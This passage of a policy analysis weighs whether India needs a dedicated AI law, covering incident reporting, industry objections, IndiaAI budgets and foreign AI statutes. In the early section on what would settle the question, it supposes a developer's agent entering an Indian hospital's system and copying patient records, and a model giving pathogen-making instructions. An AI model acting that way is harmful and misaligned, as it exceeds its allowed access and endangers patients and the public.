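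Those who doubt such powers would achieve much point out that India has few, if any, developers of the most capable models. The leading developers are American, with Chinese companies some way behind. If a foreign developer found Indian testing rules too demanding, it could withhold its best models from India. That would deprive Indian defenders of a useful tool against attackers abroad, who would still have theirs.

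Events in June show that this worry is realistic. Qualys' *CERT-In’s AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026) reports that on 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and that both were disabled worldwide. Qualys, which sells security software, argues that India lost some of its defensive access while attackers could still use other models of similar ability. If an Indian law had entitled the Safety Institute to test Mythos 5 that week, Anthropic would have had to break either Indian or American law. India's leverage over a foreign developer therefore depends partly on the developer's own government.

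This objection is strong against a power to test models before release, but weak against a duty to report incidents. A developer that finds its agent in an Indian hospital's system already has the logs, and telling the hospital is a small burden compared with leaving the Indian market. The duty would also cover any Indian company that later built a comparable model. On testing, India would probably get further by agreeing with other governments to share results than by demanding access on its own. Vaishnaw's October call for shared principles of evaluation implies this approach.

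The advisories are a reasonable way to make Indian organisations harder to attack, and CERT-In can probably make incident reporting compulsory under its existing powers. The remaining case for a new law concerns risks outside cyber security and orders that a developer might refuse.

### What would settle the question

A developer's refusal to hand over an agent's logs would be the most direct evidence. If CERT-In formally demanded them under section 70B(6) and the developer replied that the section did not apply to it, Parliament would know that it had to write the duty more clearly. If the developer accepted that the section applied but ignored the order, clearer wording would not help much, and the government would need a sanction that affects the developer's Indian business. No such refusal appears to have become public by early December, but there is also no public sign that CERT-In has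 made a formal demand. The agency could publish how many demands it sends to AI developers each year and how many they answer.

If a developer knew for months that its model had copied Indian patients' records and said nothing, voluntary disclosure would have failed, and MeitY would find it hard to defend waiting any longer. But if developers reported every known case within days for a year or two, a new duty to report would mostly require what they were already doing.

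The limits of section 70B would be clearest in an incident that involved no intrusion. If a model gave someone in India working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer's earlier tests had shown that it might, the police could prosecute the user. But CERT-In would have no cyber incident to investigate, and the Safety Institute could only ask to see the tests. MeitY has cited developments in advanced models to explain why its consultation paper is late, so it should at least specify in the paper which authority would have the power to demand those tests.

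## Would a law slow Indian AI? Industry's objection and the laws of other countries

Technology companies in India have mostly opposed a dedicated AI law. They argue that compliance would cost small firms the most, that unclear duties would put off investors, and that India is still building its own models. India tested part of this argument in March 2024, when MeitY briefly told companies to get permission before launching some AI models. Since then, AI laws have come into force in the EU, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam, and they differ widely in how they treat small companies.

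### Industry's case

Much of the cost of complying with a law does not depend on a company's size. A start-up with eight employees may have to write the same risk assessment as a bank with 100,000. The bank can give the job to an existing department, but the start-up's founder would probably write it herself, losing weeks she needs for finding customers.

ACT's *Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), a letter to the AIGEG from a trade body for small developers, argues that broad liability rules lead small firms to drop features and launch more slowly. The group also warned that these firms may not be able to use regulatory sandboxes if joining requires too much reporting. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding, so the group does not speak only for small companies, but its point about the burden on them is sound.

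The DPDP Act shows how an unclear duty can worry investors. Nagar (2025) reports in *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training* that the Internet and Mobile Association of India told MeitY that developers cannot realistically check whether people published their own data. A photograph on a public website may have been posted by the woman in it or by a former classmate, and the Act's exemption applies only if she posted it herself. A developer that collects millions of pictures cannot ask about each one, so an investor would have to guess how much of the company's training data a regulator might later declare unlawful.

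India's own models are also at an early stage. By late July 2026 the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 large and eight small, and had sanctioned 9.3 million hours of GPU time across 237 projects, Nadkarni reports. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, warned in November that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony". He was arguing for Indian technology, not against a law, but people who share his worry have good reason to dislike rules that slow Indian developers.

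Industry held much the same view before the government began to favour a law. *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a Carnegie India study, drew on interviews with 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. None of the industry representatives supported a standalone AI law. One said it was more important to "get it right rather than to act swiftly", and a start-up founder wanted light regulation that would change through trial and error.

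The companies disagreed on some points. One executive told Mohanty and Sahu that AI poses no new risks and needs no new rules, but few others shared that view. Microsoft had proposed new laws for highly capable foundation models, while Google wanted rules based on how people use AI. These positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. A law on the most capable models would affect only a few large developers, while rules on uses would put more of the work on businesses that build products with the models.

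Nasscom, the main association of Indian IT companies, set out its position two days after MeitY published the AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. It wanted the government to rely on existing statutes and amend them where it found real gaps before considering a general law, according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). Nasscom called the Guidelines' finding that India did not need a separate law "a near-verbatim reflection of our position". Seven months later, Vaishnaw told PTI that India needed a new law.

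Industry statements since then have been milder. On 18 June 2026, nine days after Vaishnaw's interview, Nasscom and a UN human rights project called for AI governance to move from principles to practice, according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). A company could support that with or without a new law. In October, Sandip Patel, who heads IBM in India, praised the country for regulating AI without "stifling innovation and investment", as IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reports. India still had no AI Act at the time, so his remark does not show how IBM would react to one.

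In November, Nasscom also proposed a government-funded scheme, initially for three years, to help IT companies adapt to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). Nasscom said AI was changing what clients want and how IT firms charge for their work. These companies therefore face a large commercial upheaval whether or not Parliament passes a law, which will make it hard to tell how much of any slowdown the law caused.

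### What the government spends on AI

The government has put a lot of money into the industry it is thinking of regulating. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees, or about $1.3 billion (a crore is ten million). The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the breakdown in its March 2026 report:

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share |
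|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to develop Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission budgets five times as much for overheads as for safety. The safety budget is about $2.5 million over five years, and the government says this part of the mission supports 13 research projects. If the whole budget went to those projects, each would get about 1.6 crore rupees on average.

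This budget excludes the AI safety work of CERT-In, the Reserve Bank and SEBI, which they fund themselves. But it is small compared with what a law might require. If the government gave 200 start-ups 10 lakh rupees (one million) each to test their products, that would cost 20 crore, almost the entire safety budget. The same sum would be about 1% of the budget for start-up financing. The government could therefore afford to help small firms comply, which would answer much of the objection about costs.

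The potential benefits of AI are much larger, though the official estimates deserve caution. MeitY told the committee that it expected AI to add $967 billion to the Indian economy by 2035. In the same answer it gave a figure of $450–500 billion by 2025, but that year had ended before the committee published its report. If the ministry's long-term forecast is even roughly right, a law that delayed useful products by a year would cost far more than the mission's budget.

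### March 2024: permission to launch

In February 2024, someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether an Indian leader was a fascist. Gemini answered that people had accused the leader of policies that some experts called fascist. Officials condemned the chatbot as unreliable and possibly illegal, according to *India Advises Pre-Approval for New AI Deployments by Tech Firms*, and Google changed its model.

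MeitY then sent online platforms an advisory on the evening of 1 March. Companies needed "the explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to users on the Indian internet, NDTV reported. They also had to label the model's output as possibly unreliable. The ministry told platforms to comply at once and to report within 15 days on what they had done.

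Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, defended the requirement by saying that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later", according to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*. He also argued that companies that complied would avoid lawsuits from consumers, but a ministry's advisory cannot take away a consumer's right to sue.

The advisory had serious drafting problems. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out that the IT Act and its rules do not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". All language models make mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have read "unreliable" to cover all of them. The ministry did not explain how to apply, how long a decision would take or how officials would judge a model. *India's Nimble AI Approach*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, says the ministry also did not specify what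 would happen to a company that ignored the advisory.

After start-ups protested, the government said that the permission requirement applied only to "significant platforms", not to start-ups. But Indian law did not define a significant platform either. The exemption would also have done little for start-ups that build on other companies' models. If Google had to wait for permission to release a new model, Indian start-ups planning to use it would have had to wait too.

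Entrepreneurs and investors in India and abroad criticized India's plan to require approval for AI model launches, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*. They included Martin Casado of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Kowatek's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

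MeitY replaced the first advisory on 15 March, two weeks after issuing it. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, but platforms still had to comply immediately, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need for New AI Models Rollout*. It kept the labels for unreliable models and advised platforms to prevent bias, tell users that AI output may be wrong, and mark possible deepfakes. AZB & Partners still listed this version among MeitY's advisories in July 2026.

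Critics of regulation took the episode as evidence that officials could halt product launches overnight without understanding what they were asking for, but ISAS took the reversal as a sign that the government could correct itself quickly. Pattanaik and other supporters of a statute concluded that a ministry should not be able to make or withdraw such a rule on its own. MeitY may not have wanted the rule, since an official told Mohanty and Sahu that it resulted from another agency's influence.

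The critics are right to object to a permission requirement without criteria. But the advisory is weak evidence about other kinds of AI law, because few proposals would make companies wait for a ministry's approval before launching ordinary products. The permission requirement also ended too soon for anyone to measure whether it delayed launches or reduced investment. The labelling duties were still in place more than two years after the protest, which suggests that companies can tolerate them, although MeitY stopped asking for reports, so nobody outside the companies knows how many comply.

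### Four foreign laws

Parliament could choose from several models. Officials were considering a broad risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching AI services in India, according to ओझा (2026), *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* ("Preparing strict rules on AI"). The EU and Vietnam have laws that rank AI systems by risk. South Korea has a shorter version with much lower fines, and Japan's law has no fines.

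| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers, sellers and business users of AI, including foreign firms whose systems' output people use in the EU | Bans on some uses, tests and records for high-risk systems, labels, documentation for general-purpose models | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Bans since February 2025, general-purpose model duties since August 2025 with fines possible since August 2026 |
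| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer products that use it | Notices and labels, risk management for high-impact AI, safety measures for the largest models | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
| Japan's AI promotion law (2025) | Mainly the government, with general expectations of businesses and the public | Businesses should try to cooperate with government policy | None | Fully in force since September 2025 |
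| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | Developers, suppliers and users of AI systems | Classification by risk, then records, assessment and human oversight for high-risk systems | Left to government decrees | In force since March 2026, with extra time for existing systems |

The EU has had the most trouble with its timetable. Its duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies that had prepared early had spent money on rules that might change, which gave an advantage to those that waited. Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design but learn from its problems, and the timetable offers the most useful lesson.

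Vietnam's law sets different duties for different stages of an AI system's life, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). Systems that were already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are used in health, education or finance. Vietnam is probably a closer comparison for India than the EU, because it is also a developing country that mostly uses models from abroad. But its law has been in force for only nine months, and many of the systems it covers do not have to comply yet.

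Japan has also tried to make AI development easier. In April 2026 its Cabinet approved a bill that would let companies train models on some personal data, including sensitive data, without consent when the risk to people is low, Khaitan & Co report. India could make a similar change through the DPDP Act, which would help developers with the problem the Internet and Mobile Association raised. So an AI law can remove burdens as well as add them, though people whose data is used for training might object.

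None of these laws would put its heaviest model duties on the projects India is now funding. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and South Korea's safety duties for large models start at 10<sup>26</sup>. If all 9.3 million sanctioned GPU hours went into training one model, on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, the total would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of Korea's. Since 237 projects share those hours, probably none would reach either threshold. India could copy these thresholds and regulate the largest foreign models while leaving its own developers alone for some years.

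### One start-up under four laws

Suppose an eight-person start-up in Coimbatore sells factories an AI assistant that interviews job applicants in Tamil and ranks them for the manager. The start-up pays an American company for access to the underlying model. India's existing discrimination laws would apply to the factory's hiring decisions, but no Indian statute would require the start-up to test its rankings.

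The EU AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk, so if India copied it, the start-up would have to assess the risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation and build the assistant so that the manager could override it. It would also have to keep logs, register the assistant and report serious incidents. It could check its own compliance without paying an outside inspector. The factory would have duties too, such as telling applicants that it uses the assistant.

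The start-up would worry less about a fine than about preparing the documents. For small firms, the EU Act caps fines at the lower of its two limits instead of the higher. If the start-up had annual revenue of €500,000 and broke the high-risk rules, the maximum fine would be 3% of that, or €15,000. But preparing the documents might take one of its eight employees several months, an amount of work that a large competitor would hardly notice.

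The EU Act would also help the start-up by requiring the American developer to tell it what the model can and cannot do, in enough detail for the start-up to meet its own duties. A company with eight employees could hardly get this information by negotiating.

South Korea's law also treats hiring as a high-impact use. The start-up would have to tell applicants that they were dealing with AI, manage the risks, keep records, provide human oversight and, as far as technically possible, explain the main reasons for a ranking. For a company this small, the maximum fine would be about the same as under the EU Act. Korea's law would be much milder than the EU Act for a large company, which might find it cheaper to pay $20,000 than to redesign its product.

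Japan's law would place almost no duties on the start-up that carry a penalty. If the assistant consistently ranked women lower, the government could investigate and give the start-up guidance. A founder worried about her reputation would probably follow it, but one who needed the next sale might not. The law would not give an applicant who missed out on a job any right to compensation.

If India copied Vietnam's law, the start-up would have to classify its own product before selling it. If it classified the assistant as high-risk, it would need records, human oversight and an assessment of whether the system met the law's requirements. The burden would depend largely on how the government defined high-risk systems. A founder could be tempted to choose too low a category, so the regulator would need enough staff to check the classifications.

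The differences would shrink if the start-up sold something less sensitive. If its chatbot only explained bus timetables, the EU Act would mostly require the start-up to tell people they were talking to a machine and to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. ACT wanted similar treatment when it asked the government not to treat simple informational tools as high-risk decisions. Industry's objection to costs is therefore weak for a timetable chatbot and strong for a recruitment system, where applicants also have the most to lose if the system is bad.

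If the start-up sold its assistant to a factory in Portugal, the EU Act would apply to it whether or not Parliament passed a law. Many Indian IT companies earn much of their income abroad, so they may already have to follow such laws. An Indian law that required different forms and tests would double their work, while one that accepted the same documents would add little. ACT asked India to follow international standards so that small firms can "build once and serve customers worldwide".

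### Do such laws reduce investment or delay products?

It is too early to say much about how AI laws affect investment. The timetable for the EU's high-risk duties has been too unsettled for anyone to study their effects, South Korea is not yet issuing fines, and Japan's law requires little of companies. Any study of these laws would mostly measure how companies felt about future rules.

The best evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that European technology ventures closed fewer funding deals, relative to American ones, after the law took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the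 law led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half.

These effects are large, and industry can fairly cite them. But the GDPR covered almost every company that handled personal data, while the main duties in most AI laws apply to a much smaller group of systems. The studies also covered only the first few years, when companies were still learning the rules. And some of the apps that left may have been collecting data without good reason, so losing them may not have hurt users.

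There is also some evidence that regulation delays products, though most of it comes from companies themselves. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from the EU because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European iPhone users got them about five months after Americans did. The AI Act did not cause this delay. Apple was also in a dispute with the European Commission at the time and had an interest in showing Europeans what they were missing because of regulation.

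The evidence from India is even weaker. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reported that Indian generative AI start-ups raised $760 million in the first half of 2024. During those six months, MeitY issued an advisory requiring permission for new models, then dropped the requirement. The figure shows that investors did not abandon the start-ups, but not that the advisory was harmless, because nobody knows how much they would have raised without it, and the permission rule lasted only two weeks.

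Some VPN companies removed their servers from India in 2022 after the government demanded customer records. India lost the servers and did not get the records. An AI law could fail in the same way if its duties applied only to companies with an office or servers in India, because it would penalize firms for investing there.

Comparing South Korea and Japan might eventually be a much better test. They are neighbours with large technology industries, and their laws took full effect within five months of each other. If Korean start-ups that make high-impact products began to raise less money than similar Japanese ones after Korea started issuing fines, industry would have good evidence for its case. Researchers would need at least a year or two of data and would have to allow for other differences between the countries.

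### Would clear rules help companies?

Supporters of a law reply that legal uncertainty already costs companies money. In the Coimbatore example, a factory's lawyers might ask the start-up to cover all losses if a rejected applicant sues. The start-up could not price that promise, because no Indian court has decided who is liable for such an assistant's answers. If a law set clear rules, the start-up could show the factory that it had done the required tests, and the two companies could agree on a sensible limit to its liability.

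Some of industry's own statements support this reply. ACT told the AIGEG that the law should state which features developers may offer freely, which need safeguards and which are forbidden, because unsure developers filter too much or withdraw features. The lawyer Pavan Duggal, who wants minimal regulation, also wants the rules to be "very, very clear", according to New Kerala (2026). A short statute could satisfy both ACT and Duggal.

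IMA India's *Rules of an Unruly Game*, which draws on interviews with executives, reports that big regulated firms are governing themselves ahead of the law. Patel told IANS that Infosys, one of India's largest IT companies, had dropped its own system for managing AI models and bought IBM's. He was promoting his own product, but the sale suggests that companies will pay for this kind of control even when no law requires it. *Rules of an Unruly Game* also reports that regulated sectors are passing the burden of compliance on to others. A small supplier may therefore have to fill in a different questionnaire for every bank it sells to, and a single national standard could be cheaper for it than meeting each customer's separate requirements.

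State governments may add further rules. Karnataka, whose capital Bengaluru is the centre of India's technology industry, drafted a bill in April 2026 that would require labels on AI-generated content, penalise misuse and create a state regulator, according to Khaitan & Co. If other states followed with different rules, a start-up might have to adapt its product for each state. A central law could prevent that, but only if Parliament made clear that it overrides state laws on the same subject.

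The reply fails if the new law is unclear. The DPDP Act is a statute, yet developers still do not know how far they can rely on its exemption for public data. The March 2024 advisory increased uncertainty. If an Indian law put strict duties on "high-risk AI" and left the government to define the term later, the Coimbatore start-up would not know whether its product was covered, and its original question would still be unanswered.

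South Korea partly solves this problem by letting a company ask the ministry whether its product counts as high-impact. India could do the same and add a 30-day deadline, after which a start-up that had received no answer could treat its product as not high-impact. India's ministry would need enough trained staff to answer, and it would have to publish its answers so that other companies could rely on them. Otherwise the procedure could end up working like the permission system of March 2024.

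Parliament could also put more of the work on the companies best able to do it. The American developer knows far more about its model than the start-up does, and testing the model once costs much less than having every Indian customer test it. Such a duty would help Indian companies, most of which seem likely to build on foreign models for some time. According to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, even Sarvam, which has received government support to develop Indian models, has announced a service for running open models that includes several from China. But the developer of an open model may have no business relationship with India, so the duty would work better for models that companies sell.

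A law that kept the basic duties for every high-risk product and reduced the paperwork for small firms, with standard forms and free testing, would be better than one that exempted all start-ups. A full exemption would be simpler, and the DPDP Act already lets the government exempt start-ups it names from several duties, but software that wrongly rejects an applicant does the same harm whatever the size of the company that made it. The better law would also start those duties only after the forms and technical standards were ready, which the EU did not manage.
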